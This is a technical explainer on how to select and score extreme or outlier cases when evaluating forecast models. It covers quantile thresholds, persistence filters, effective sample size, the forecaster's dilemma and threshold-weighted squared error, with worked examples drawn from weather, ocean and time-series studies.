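Quantiles from an earlier archive are fixed before the test, so the share of test cases beyond them can vary, and it drifts as the climate warms. If the average temperature has risen by 0.3 standard deviations since the reference period, 8.9% of days are above the old 95th percentile, 2.1% above the 99th and 0.26% above the 99.9th, so rarer heat increases in frequency by a larger factor. Only 2.6% of days are below the old 5th percentile.

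The counts for 2020 in *Towards Fair Comparisons* are consistent with this. About 34% of grid points had at least one monthly record high temperature relative to 1979 to 2019, but only 7% had a record low. Air pressure records were more evenly split, with highs at 18% of points and lows at 15%. A heat set built from an old archive therefore has far more cases than the matching cold set, and many of the heat cases reflect general warming as well as unusual weather.

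Zu and colleagues avoid this by letting the threshold follow the trend. A moving threshold finds days that are unusual for today's climate, while a fixed one finds days that are unusual compared with the model's training years, so the choice depends on the question. Using a moving threshold also required them to assume that the trend continued after 2021, when their sea temperature archive ends, because the test took place in 2026.

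The archive must also be long enough for the quantile. Wessel and colleagues have 39 years of data, or about 1,200 values for each grid cell, month and hour. About 60 of these lie above the 95th percentile, but only one lies above the 99.9th, so that threshold is almost the same as the highest value on record. Successive days are also similar, which makes the thresholds less certain. If every five days amount to one independent value, a threshold meant to select 5% of days will typically select from 3.6% to 6.4%, even in an unchanging climate.

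### One tail or both

For some variables, only one tail matters. In *Towards Fair Comparisons*, Biegert and colleagues test both high and low values of temperature and pressure, but only high values of wind and precipitation, because very light wind or a single day without rain rarely does harm.

When both tails matter, a single score for the two can hide large differences between them. In the Baghdad test, N-BEATS had the lowest error of the four models on hot days but almost twice the error of MMWSTM-ADRAN+ on cold days. Its RMSE over the two sets combined would be 2.27 °C, which would not show how well it did on hot days. Two 5% tails make up 10% of the cases, so "the most extreme 5%" can mean either one 5% tail or 2.5% at each end.

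### From the 90th percentile to the record

A higher threshold selects more unusual cases but fewer of them. One year of twice-daily forecasts gives 730 cases per place. The table shows how many of them lie above each threshold on average, and how many separate events they form if each event lasts five days, or ten cases:

| Threshold | Cases per year | Events per year | Average time between events |
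|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 73 | 7.3 | 50 days |
| 95th percentile | 36.5 | 3.7 | 100 days |
| 99th percentile | 7.3 | 0.7 | 500 days |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.7 | 0.07 | 14 years |

The return period is the average time between events, and engineers use it to express how rare a flood or storm is. It can differ greatly from what the percentile suggests. Only one day in 1,000 is above the 99.9th percentile, but because these days come in groups of five, the station has such an event only about once in 14 years. Real runs of the highest values are usually shorter, so events at the top thresholds would be somewhat more frequent than in the table. A forty-year archive is too short to estimate the level with a 100-year return period directly, so researchers have to fit a statistical distribution to the tail and extrapolate.

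According to Zhang and colleagues, test sets are often so small that evaluators settle for a threshold at the 95th percentile of the test data, which captures mostly moderate extremes. They use records instead. A record is the highest value in the archive, so its rarity depends on the archive's length. In an unchanging climate, the chance that a given July sets a new record is 1 in 11 after ten years of data and 1 in 40 after 39 years.

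The number of usable cases falls as the threshold rises, and how fast it falls depends on the shape of the tail. The supplement to *Beyond the record* (2026) counts how often values over land in 2022 exceeded the old record by at least a margin k, measured on a scale derived from ERA5. There were 5,129 heat cases at k = 0, 610 at k = 1 and 28 at k = 2. The number of cold cases fell much more slowly, from 1,665 to 446 and then 203.

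### Which data decide that a threshold was exceeded

Weather archives differ more on extremes than on averages. Wessel and colleagues used thresholds from ERA5 to count the heat records for 2022 in both ERA5 and the starting states of HRES. They found 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the unmatched records occur on similar days in nearby cells. Even at the 90th percentile, only 65% of the cases in ERA5 are also in the HRES data.

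The disagreement is larger for wind. Zhang and colleagues found 53,345 wind records for 2020 in ERA5 and 338,235 in the starting states of HRES, over six times as many, again with thresholds from ERA5. They suggest that the higher resolution of HRES may explain the difference. A finer grid can represent local gusts and mountain winds that a coarser one smooths out, so many of these "records" may reflect a change of dataset rather than unusual weather. Taking thresholds and outcomes from the same source avoids this problem. Wessel and colleagues did this in a separate test against 5,778 weather stations, comparing each station with its own history.

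The ocean-forecast framework of Zu and colleagues shows how the choice of cases can affect the results. They tested three learned models, Wenhai, Skyocean and ST-base, in the northwestern Pacific. The test used 120 daily forecasts between January and April 2026, with lead times of one to seven days. For sea surface temperature and sea level anomalies (sea level minus its long-term mean), they compared the RMSE over all cases with the RMSE above the 90th and below the 10th percentile.

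The errors were generally larger in the tails than over all cases, and larger for cold water and low sea levels than for warm water and high sea levels. Even an ideal forecast of the mean does worse when the outcome is extreme, so larger tail errors are not necessarily a fault in the models. The three models' errors were also more similar in warm water than in cold, so testing only the warm tail would have understated their differences.

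For sea level, Zu and colleagues tested Skyocean against AVISO, a set of maps that merges measurements from several satellites, and SWOT, a newer satellite that resolves finer detail. Skyocean's error in the tails was substantially larger against SWOT. Skyocean was trained on AVISO maps and also receives them as input, which may partly explain its lower error against AVISO. But the comparison can't isolate this effect, because the two references also differ in resolution and the thresholds came from AVISO in both cases.

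### How many independent events there are

The 36 cases above the 95th percentile at one place come from only about four events if each lasts five days. If a model misjudges a heat wave on Monday, it will probably misjudge it on Tuesday too, so the second error adds little information. For groups of m cases whose errors have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective sample size is

n(eff) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

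With n = 36 and m = 10, the effective sample size is 3.6 if the errors within an event are identical, 6.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and 13 if it is 0.2.

Suppose a model has an RMSE of 2.0 °C on these cases and its errors are normal with a mean of zero. If all 36 errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.6 to 2.6 °C. With only four independent errors, it would run from 1.2 to 5.7 °C. A competitor with an RMSE of 3 °C would seem clearly worse if we assumed 36 independent errors, but with only four it could well be just as good.

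Evaluators usually pool cases from many places, but this adds less information when the errors at those places are correlated. If the average correlation between the errors at K places is r, they are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)r) independent places, which is never more than 1/r. If the average correlation were 0.01, the 244,450 land cells in the study by Zhang and colleagues would be equivalent to only about 100 independent places.

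A heat wave covering 1,000 by 1,000 km contains more than a thousand of these cells. If it broke the record in each cell once a day for five days, it would add over 6,000 cases to the test set. About 25 such heat waves would account for all the heat records of 2020. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one event can count many times in neighbouring cells, and leave a solution to future work. To reduce the dependence between cases close in time, they repeated their test with only the largest exceedance per month at each grid point.

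The number of records per grid point also indicates how strongly they cluster. In *Towards Fair Comparisons*, Biegert and colleagues count 28,490 heat records in 2020 at about 9,800 grid points, an average of 2.9 per point with at least one record. The average for wind is only 1.3. Heat records thus tend to come in runs, while wind records are mostly single cases, so the same number of records provides more independent evidence for wind than for heat.

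Confidence intervals often ignore the dependence between scores from neighbouring days and places. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert and colleagues assume the scores are independent and warn that the true intervals are probably wider. They add that the scores are less dependent than the weather itself, because a good forecast already accounts for much of what neighbouring days and places share. Testing the difference between two models case by case also helps, since both are scored on the same events.

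Wessel and colleagues use a moving-block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws stretches of neighbouring cases rather than single ones and recalculates the score each time. They estimate that one learned model improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 24% in forecasting whether a heat record would occur, with a 90% interval from 23% to 26%. But all the stretches come from 2022, so the interval doesn't account for how the result would change in a year with different heat waves. They caution that individual events strongly affect the results at single grid points, and recommend testing on more years.

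### Named events and other ways to select cases

Evaluators can choose well-known events by hand instead of applying a threshold, as in ExtremeWeatherBench. They know these events mattered and can study in detail what went wrong in a forecast. But events become well known partly because many people live in their path, and researchers who choose freely may end up with cases that favor one model. A threshold rule selects the same cases from the same data no matter who applies it, and it includes extremes that nobody noticed.

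Forecast models may perform differently from place to place even within a single event. Wessel and colleagues looked at forecasts for London, Paris and Brussels on 19 July 2022, when temperatures in all three cities exceeded their 1979–2017 records. In London, the temperature was higher than every member of ECMWF's ensemble predicted 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the learned models still gave it a substantial probability. In Paris, all the models captured the heat. In Brussels, the learned models were at first too hot, and ECMWF's ensemble was too cool at every lead time shown.

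Both named events and the thresholds described so far select cases by their outcome, which nobody knows when the forecast starts. Selecting cases this way favours models that predict extremes too often, because it leaves out their false alarms.

An evaluator can also select cases by the forecast, for example all days on which a model predicted a record. This suits someone who has received a warning and wants to know how far to trust it. But it leaves out the extremes that the model missed, and it gives each model a different set of cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, which left far fewer cases than selection by outcome.

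Selection by the model's input picks forecasts that start from extreme conditions, such as a temperature above the 95th percentile. The set is known in advance and is the same for all models that start from the same data. But it misses many extremes that develop from ordinary conditions, and it includes many starts that don't lead to an extreme. If the temperatures at the start and on the target day are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, only about a quarter of the starts above the 95th percentile lead to a target day above it, and about three quarters of the extreme target days follow a start below it.

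## What does a persistence filter add to a threshold?

A quantile threshold measures how unusual a value is, but not how long the anomaly lasts or how hard it is to predict. Evaluators can add a second rule for either property, and "persistence filter" could describe both rules. A duration filter keeps an anomaly only if it lasts a minimum number of time steps. A naive-forecast filter drops the cases that persistence, or another simple forecast, already gets right. These two rules can keep almost opposite sets of days. The term does not seem to have an agreed meaning in work on outlier test sets, so a paper that uses it has to state its rule.

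### Duration filters

The best-known duration rule comes from oceanography. A marine heatwave is a period in which the sea surface is warmer than the 90th percentile for the date on at least five consecutive days. Kim, Lee and Chung (2026), in *EastAsiaClimateExtremes*, a dataset of extreme events over East Asia, follow a framework that Hobday and colleagues published in 2016 and extend it to heat on land and heavy rain. They call the rule a "minimum persistence" criterion. It has two settings, the minimum duration and the longest gap allowed between days above the threshold:

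| Event | Minimum duration | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Marine heatwave | 5 days | 2 days |
| Unusually high air temperature | 3 days | 5 days |
| Heavy rain, looser rule | 1 day | 3 days |
| Heavy rain, stricter rule | 3 days | 3 days |

The result depends on whether the evaluator first drops short runs or joins runs across short gaps. Suppose the air temperature is above the threshold on days 1, 2, 5 and 6. Dropping all runs shorter than three days first leaves no events, while joining runs first gives one six-day event that includes two days that were not extreme.

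The looser rain rule has a minimum of one day, so it removes nothing and only joins neighbouring wet days into one event. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) similarly treats extreme rain within 48 hours and 300 km as a single event. Such rules prevent one storm from being counted many times, but they do not remove noise.

A minimum duration of three days removes nearly all isolated sensor errors and keeps many real warm spells. If the values above the 95th percentile were independent random errors, only 0.7% of them would belong to runs of three days or more. Real anomalies cluster much more. In a normally distributed series where each day has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, a day above the 95th percentile has a 64% chance of being followed by another, and the average run lasts about 2.7 days.

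A persistence filter also removes real events that are short, such as a flash flood or a one-day windstorm, and keeps readings from a sensor stuck at a high value for a week. It can change which seasons the remaining events come from. At a grid point in South Korea in 2024, Kim and colleagues found that warm days in spring and summer were mostly isolated, while a long warm period in late summer and autumn met the three-day rule.

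*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) presents a neural network that forecasts electricity demand on five grids in the United States and Europe. The paper uses a duration filter to define a separate test subset of heatwaves and cold snaps, each lasting at least three days. Every day of a heatwave has a maximum temperature above the 95th percentile for the calendar month, and every day of a cold snap has a minimum temperature below the 5th percentile. These periods make up 6.2% to 9.8% of the test hours, depending on the grid.

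That share is high, because two 5% tails contain about 10% of days before any duration rule is applied. Either the filter removed few days or the test years, 2022 and 2023, were unusually extreme. The percentiles come from data for 2015 to 2023, which include the test years.

The subset in this study is chosen by temperature, while the model forecasts demand, so it includes a hot Sunday with ordinary demand but not a surge in demand during mild weather. A separate noise rule deletes hourly demand values more than three standard deviations from the median of the surrounding week. According to the paper, this removes meter errors and keeps real extremes, but it could also delete a short, genuine spike.

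Longer minimum durations leave fewer events. Mason and Thomson, in *How well can we forecast severe heat or cold?*, map how well ECMWF's ensemble distinguishes hot and cold spells from other days. Although they require only two consecutive days above the 95th percentile or below the 5th, some regions have too few spells to score.

Many evaluators use no duration rule. In the ocean test described in the previous section, Zu and colleagues count each day and grid point separately. *DaYu-TC* (2026) does the same when testing a tropical cyclone forecasting system on wind and pressure anomalies beyond the local 95th percentile. *Accurate Mediterranean Sea forecasting via graph-based deep learning* (2025) gives the five-day definition of a marine heatwave but tests its model on single days above the 90th percentile. Testing single days allows a separate detection score for each of 15 lead times,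 and such a score is harder to define for an event that covers several of them.

A threshold selects test days by their outcome, and a duration filter also selects them by what happens afterwards. The first hot day of a heatwave is in the test set only because the next two were also hot. If a model predicts a week of heat but the heat ends after one day, the test set excludes both that day and the false alarms that follow.

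### Naive-forecast filters

For a forecast made h days ahead, a naive-forecast filter based on persistence keeps a case only if

|y(t+h) − y(t)| > δ

Here y(t) is the latest observed value, y(t+h) is the outcome, and δ is the largest error that still counts as a good forecast. An evaluator can apply the filter to the cases beyond a quantile threshold or to the whole test set. The filter can also use a simple forecast other than persistence. For monthly sales, this could be the value from the same month last year. For a car, it could be a path at constant speed and direction, and the filter would then keep the moments when the driver brakes or turns.

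The number of cases that remain depends strongly on the variable and the lead time. Otero, Özer and colleagues, in *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting*, compare persistence with four learned models on data from 2021 and 2022. Soil dries out and fills up slowly, so persistence is hard to beat at first. These are the RMSEs in normalised units:

| Forecast | Days 1–5 | Days 21–25 | Days 46–50 |
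|---|---|---|---|
| SMCast (their model) | 0.213 | 0.252 | 0.307 |
| CrossFormer | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.316 |
| U-Net | 0.217 | 0.262 | 0.320 |
| E3D-LSTM | 0.259 | 0.313 | 0.398 |
| Persistence | 0.216 | 0.279 | 0.371 |

Over the first five days, only SMCast had a lower error than persistence, and its skill against persistence was about 0.03. By days 46 to 50, that skill was about 0.32. A filter with a fixed δ would therefore drop many more cases at short lead times than at long ones. The outlier sets for different lead times would then contain different cases, so a change in a model's score from one lead time to the next would partly reflect that difference.

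### Ten days under each rule

The invented series below gives the temperature on ten days, in °C above normal. The day before the series starts was 1 °C above normal. The threshold is 5 °C. The duration filter requires at least three consecutive days above the threshold, and the naive-forecast filter requires the persistence forecast to be wrong by more than 3 °C.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
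|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence forecast | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Size of error | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Threshold alone | | kept | | | kept | kept | kept | kept | | |
| Threshold and duration filter | | | | | kept | kept | kept | kept | | |
| Threshold and naive-forecast filter | | kept | | | kept | | | | | |
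| Naive-forecast filter alone | | kept | kept | | kept | | | | kept | |

The duration filter removes the spike on day 2 and keeps the whole warm spell. The naive-forecast filter keeps the spike but only the first day of the warm spell, because the persistence forecast is almost right from day 6 to day 8. Applying both filters along with the threshold leaves only day 5.

The MSE of persistence is 11.5 over all ten days and 12.6 over the five days above the threshold. It is 6.75 over the days that the duration filter keeps and 30.5 over the two that the naive-forecast filter keeps. Two papers could therefore report errors on "persistent anomalies" in the same data that differ by a factor of more than four.

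Day 9, when the warm spell ends, is in the test set only if the naive-forecast filter is used without the threshold, because persistence is wrong by 5 °C that day but the outcome is ordinary. Used alone, the filter also keeps day 3, when the temperature only returned to normal after the spike. If the spike was a sensor error, that one error adds two cases to the test set.

### Onset and end

Once a long event has begun, persistence predicts most of it. At a lead time of h days, persistence misses the first h days of an event, is right about the rest, and continues to predict the event for h days after it ends. For a ten-day heatwave, it is right on nine days at a one-day lead time but on only five at a five-day lead time. At a five-day lead time, it misses a five-day heatwave entirely. A duration filter makes the test set easier for persistence only when the events it keeps are longer than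 the lead time.

A single score over a ten-day heatwave can therefore hide a late warning. Separate scores for the first day, the later days and the first day after the event are more informative. Kim and colleagues give an example of why the first day matters. They compared ECMWF forecasts for the third week ahead with ERA5 at one grid point in South Korea in 2023. When unusually warm weeks occurred in early March, late October and early December, the forecast either stayed below its threshold or crossed it late.

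Even with separate scores, the bias from the threshold itself remains. Suppose a normally distributed series has mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between consecutive days, and that earlier days add no further information. The forecast for tomorrow with the lowest expected squared error is then 0.9 times today's value. Its MSE is 1 − ρ² = 0.19, compared with 2(1 − ρ) = 0.20 for persistence.

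Now take only the days on which the outcome is 2, which is two standard deviations above the mean. On the days before them, the values have a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19. The MSE of each forecast is its squared average error plus the variance of its errors:

Persistence: (2 − 1.8)² + 0.19 = 0.23

Optimal forecast: (2 − 0.9 × 1.8)² + 0.9² × 0.19 = 0.30

Persistence now has the lower error, although it is the worse forecast over all days. The optimal forecast varies less than persistence, so it again has larger errors when the outcome is extreme. Persistence has the lower expected squared error whenever the outcome is more than 1.18 standard deviations above or below the mean, which happens on 24% of days.

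This table shows how the result depends on the choice of days, with the 95th percentile as the threshold:

| Days in the test set | Optimal forecast | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| All days above the threshold | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| First day of an event | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Later days of an event | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| First day after an event | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Days that follow a day above the threshold | 0.19 | 0.23 |

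A threshold alone can thus favour the naive persistence forecast, and a duration filter doesn't correct this. Persistence has the lower error on both the first and the later days of an event. The optimal forecast has a much lower error on the first day after the event, which neither the threshold nor the duration filter includes. When the first day of an event and the first day after it are taken together, the errors are almost equal, at 0.40 for the optimal forecast and 0.41 for persistence.

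The last row selects days by the latest value known when the forecast starts. The optimal forecast then has lower error than persistence again, as expected. A learned model can therefore lose to persistence on an outlier set even if it has learned at least as much as persistence captures.

### Hard series and anomalous observations

Another approach defines difficulty entirely by the errors of a simple forecast. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024), in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, did this for 99,140 monthly, quarterly and yearly series from past forecasting competitions. They used the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last value from the same season, such as last July's sales for this July. They compared NHITS, a neural network for forecasting many steps ahead, with six classical methods.

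The study measured errors with SMAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. It counted a series as hard if the seasonal naive forecast's SMAPE on it was above the 95th percentile across all series, which selected about 5,000 series. NHITS had the lowest average error overall and on the hard series, but its lead was considerably smaller on the hard ones.

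The same paper also tested single anomalous observations, defined as values outside the seasonal naive forecast's 99% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome 99% of the time. On these observations, NHITS had a higher average error than ETS, an exponential smoothing method that forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with more weight on recent ones.

*ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. It kept the rule for anomalies but counted the worst 10% of series as hard. NHITS again had the lowest error over all series. On the hard ones, however, simple exponential smoothing, which has no trend or season, had the best average, followed by ETS and Theta, another classical method.

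The two studies differ on whether NHITS leads on hard series. The later study left out yearly series, used shorter forecast periods, tuned the neural networks instead of using one default configuration, and set the cut-off at the 90th percentile instead of the 95th. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking.

The choice of baseline probably matters too. The seasonal naive forecast does badly on series without a regular season, so its worst series are likely to include many of these. In *ModelRadar*, simple exponential smoothing did well on series without a season and had the highest error on seasonal ones. Its lead on the hard series may therefore be due to their lack of a season, rather than a general advantage of simple methods on difficult series. SMAPE also makes series with small values look hard. An error of 1 gives a SMAPE of 67% when the forecast is 2 and the outcome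 is 1, but only 1% when they are 102 and 101.

In *ModelRadar*, NHITS was best on normal observations, but ETS, Theta and the Temporal Fusion Transformer all had lower errors than NHITS on anomalous ones. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that neural networks may handle anomalies worse than classical methods do. But the Temporal Fusion Transformer is a neural network, so the results do not cleanly separate neural networks from classical methods.

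The interval rule works like a naive-forecast filter without a threshold, so an anomaly doesn't have to be an extreme value. If a shop sold three times its usual amount last July because of a festival, the seasonal naive forecast predicts the same sales this July. Normal sales this July would then count as an anomaly. A method that averages over several years would forecast them well, but that isn't evidence that it could have predicted the festival's effect on sales.

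### Selecting cases by a baseline's error

Even a good baseline looks bad on cases chosen for its large errors. If two equally good forecasts, A and B, have normal errors with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, then on the 10% of cases where A's errors are largest, A has an MSE of 4.39 and B has an MSE of 1.85. Selecting by B's errors would reverse these figures. The seasonal naive forecast's poor score on hard series in the studies by Cerqueira and colleagues is therefore not evidence that the other methods are better at difficult forecasts.

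The filter can also bias the rankings of the other models. If model C's errors are more strongly correlated with the baseline's than model D's are, C will look worse on the selected cases even if it is just as good overall.

The selected cases also contain a lot of unpredictable noise. In the series with a correlation of 0.9, persistence has an MSE of 0.88 on the 10% of days when its errors are largest. The optimal forecast has an MSE of 0.80 on those days, over four times its usual 0.19. No forecast based on the same information could have a lower expected squared error over all days, so most of the error on the selected days comes from changes that no model could have predicted. The optimal forecast's skill against persistence still rises, from 0.05 over all days to 0.09 on the selected days.

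Evaluators can reduce these problems in several ways:

- They can leave the baseline out of the comparison and use it only to select cases. This doesn't help a competing model that makes similar errors, so it is worth repeating the test with a different baseline.
- For whole series, they can measure the baseline's error in an earlier period and test the models in a later one. A series that is hard by nature will usually be hard in both periods, while a random shock in the first will not usually recur in the second.
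- For single observations, they can require a second sensor or a neighbouring station to confirm the anomaly. A duration filter does something similar with the following days, at the cost of losing short events.

Expected shortfall does not use a common baseline. Cerqueira and colleagues borrow this measure from finance and average each model's error over the 5% of series on which that model does worst. NHITS had the best result in the 2024 study, but on anomalous observations, simple exponential smoothing and Theta had a better expected shortfall than NHITS. Because each model has its own set of worst cases, the measure does not show how two models handle the same event.

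Evaluators can also select cases by properties known before the outcome. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) applies this idea to maps of fungal diversity, not to time series. The worst tenth of its predictions accounted for 39.7% of the total absolute error. The samples behind those predictions had on average 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest. An evaluator could therefore build a hard test set from sparsely sampled places without looking at the errors. In forecasting, the equivalent would be a test set of starting conditions with few close matches in the training data.

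With simulated data, the evaluator knows which part of an outcome is noise. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) describes an experiment that adds up to four artificial outliers to a test period of 20 steps and measures forecast errors against the original values. An outlier therefore worsens a model's score only if it disturbs the model's later forecasts. With real data the clean values are unknown, and a large error on a single day could be a failure of the model, a faulty reading or bad luck.

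## How can forecasts of extremes be scored without rewarding exaggeration?

Evaluators can avoid rewarding exaggeration by scoring every test case, not only those with extreme outcomes, with a formula that emphasizes values beyond a threshold. Some of these formulas still give honest forecasts the best expected score. They differ in how they treat misses (extremes that occurred without being forecast) and false alarms (forecast extremes that did not occur). Some also barely distinguish a skilful forecaster from one who never predicts an extreme.

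### The forecaster's dilemma

If evaluators look only at cases in which an extreme occurred, a forecaster does well by always predicting an extreme. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed it in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3, both normal with mean zero, so the outcomes have variance 1.

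The perfect forecaster knows the signal and forecasts it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and always forecasts 0. The extremist knows the signal but deliberately adds 2.5 to it every time. The table gives their mean absolute error (MAE) and MSE, first over all cases and then over the 5% with the highest outcomes:

| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MSE, all cases | MAE, top 5% | MSE, top 5% |
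|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist's MSE is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but a quarter lower than the perfect forecaster's on the top 5% of observed values. The extremist forecasts a value above the 95th percentile 93% of the time, and scoring only the top 5% leaves out all the resulting false alarms.

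A forecaster who knows nothing about the signal can do even better on these cases by always forecasting 2.06, the average of the top 5% of outcomes. This forecaster's expected MSE is 0.14 on the top 5%, about a fifteenth of the perfect forecaster's, but 5.25 over all cases.

People often judge forecasters this way in public debate. Lerch and colleagues recall that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it. In Italy, prosecutors put scientists on trial for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six of them in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Lerch and colleagues also cite Denrell and Fang's study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters, which found that forecasters who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

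### Why exaggeration lowers the error

The outcome-weighted MSE is the MSE over the k cases whose outcome exceeded a threshold t:

owMSE = (1/k) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)², summed over cases with yᵢ > t

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error over all cases is the mean outcome, E[Y]. Over these k cases, it is E[Y | Y > t], the mean outcome given that an extreme occurs, which does not depend on how likely an extreme is. In the earlier example, the river stands at 1 m and has a 10% chance of rising to 5 m. If the evaluator scores only days when the river rises above 3 m, the best forecast is 5 m, and it would still be 5 m if the chance were one in a thousand.

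The less predictable the outcome, the more a forecaster can exaggerate and still reduce its outcome-weighted MSE. In the simulation, when an extreme occurs, the perfect forecast is too low by 2.06v on average, where v is the share of the variance that is noise. Adding any positive constant smaller than twice that amount reduces the outcome-weighted MSE. With v = 2/3 the limit is 2.75, so the extremist, which adds 2.5, scores better than the perfect forecaster. With v = 0.1 the limit is 0.41, and the extremist would score worse. Some smaller exaggeration would still reduce the error unless the outcome were perfectly predictable.

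Because predictability falls with lead time, the reward for exaggeration is larger in a ten-day forecast than in a one-day forecast. A developer who compares several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest outcome-weighted MSE will tend to choose one that predicts extremes too often, even without intending to.

### Selecting cases by the forecast

Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome exposes exaggeration. If a forecaster makes the best use of the available information and forecasts the mean, the outcomes that follow a forecast of 2 average 2. The perfect forecaster in the simulation meets this standard, but when the extremist forecasts 2, the outcomes average −0.5. In cases where each forecaster predicts a value above the 95th percentile, the expected MSE is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.92 for the extremist.

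However, the two sets of cases are very different. Out of 10,000 forecasts, about 22 from the perfect forecaster and 9,300 from the extremist would be above the threshold. To compare two systems on the same cases, an evaluator might therefore select those in which either system predicted an extreme. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows that this rule also rewards dishonest forecasts.

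In Taggart's example, a meteorological agency compares two systems on hours with heavy rain, defined as at least 20 mm. System B's developers see system A's forecast before they issue their own. Suppose A forecasts 6 mm, while B's developers expect 14 mm on average. Forecasting 14 mm would leave the hour out of the test set, so B's developers gain by forecasting 20 mm, which is 6 mm more than they expect. The hour is then included, and B's expected squared error is 6² = 36 plus the variance of the outcome, compared with 8² = 64 plus the same variance for A.

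The agency could instead select only the hours in which A forecasts at least 20 mm. B's developers cannot influence that selection, but A's developers can keep the test set empty by capping A's forecasts at 19.9 mm. The agency would then have no grounds for replacing A with B.

Evaluators can avoid rewarding exaggeration by selecting cases using information that none of the competitors controls, such as the season, the observed starting conditions or the forecast of a system outside the comparison. An ordinary MSE on those cases still favours honest forecasts of the mean.

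### Threshold-weighted squared error

Taggart's own solution keeps all the cases and divides the squared error of each into a part above the threshold and a part below it. The part above the threshold t is

S(x, y) = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome, and (z)₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted MSE is the average of S over all cases. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert and colleagues write the formula separately for each type of case. The examples in the table have a threshold of 0:

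| Case | Score | Example | Score in the example | Ordinary squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | (x − y)² | Forecast 1, outcome 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Miss | (y − t)² | Forecast −1, outcome 1 | 1 | 4 |
| False alarm | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) | Forecast 1, outcome −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | Forecast −1, outcome −2 | 0 | 1 |

The miss and the false alarm each have a squared error of 4. For the miss, 1 of the 4 comes from the part above the threshold and 3 from the part below, and for the false alarm the split is reversed. For upper extremes, the evaluator uses only the part above, so the false alarm counts three times as much as the miss.

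Taggart's economic interpretation of the score explains this ratio. Suppose that many users each have their own decision level θ and act if the forecast exceeds it. If the forecast leads a user to the wrong decision, the user's regret is the distance between θ and the outcome. The score is then twice the regret added up over all levels above t:

S(x, y) = 2 ∫ |y − θ| dθ, over all θ > t that lie between x and y

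In both examples, users with levels θ between 0 and 1 make the wrong decision. Their regret is 1 − θ after the miss and θ + 1 after the false alarm, averaging 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. Biegert and colleagues caution that this factor of three comes from the formula and is not an economic cost ratio.

The ratio is three only for mirrored errors. The penalty for a miss is the same however low the forecast was, so a forecast of −10 and an outcome of 1 still give a score of 1. The penalty for a false alarm grows as the outcome falls further below the threshold, so a forecast of 1 and an outcome of −10 give a score of 21.

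Despite this asymmetry, an honest forecast of the mean always has the lowest possible expected score. If the mean μ is above the threshold, it is the only best forecast. If μ is below, every forecast below the threshold is equally good. For a forecast x above the threshold, the expected score is

E[(Y − t)₊²] + (x − μ)² − (t − μ)²

while for any forecast at or below the threshold it is simply E[(Y − t)₊²]. With a threshold of 3 m, any river forecast up to 3 m therefore has an expected score of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. A forecast of 5 m has an expected score of 10.8, because there is a 90% chance of a false alarm that costs 12. The 5 m forecast would have a lower score than one below 3 m only if the chance of a flood were above 75%.

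The score can show differences that the overall MSE does not. Taggart simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of two systems with almost the same MSE, 4.14 for system A and 4.02 for system B. A's errors are small when the outcome is below 10 and large when it is above, while B's errors are about the same size for all outcomes. Above a threshold of 10, A's score is 3.53 and B's is 1.36. Below it, A's is 0.61 and B's is 2.65.

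The threshold can be gradual. In an example with daily rainfall in Sydney, Taggart lets the weight rise from 0 at 35.8 mm, a level exceeded on about 12 days a year, to 1 at 42.2 mm, exceeded on about 6. Two days with almost the same rainfall then get almost the same weight.

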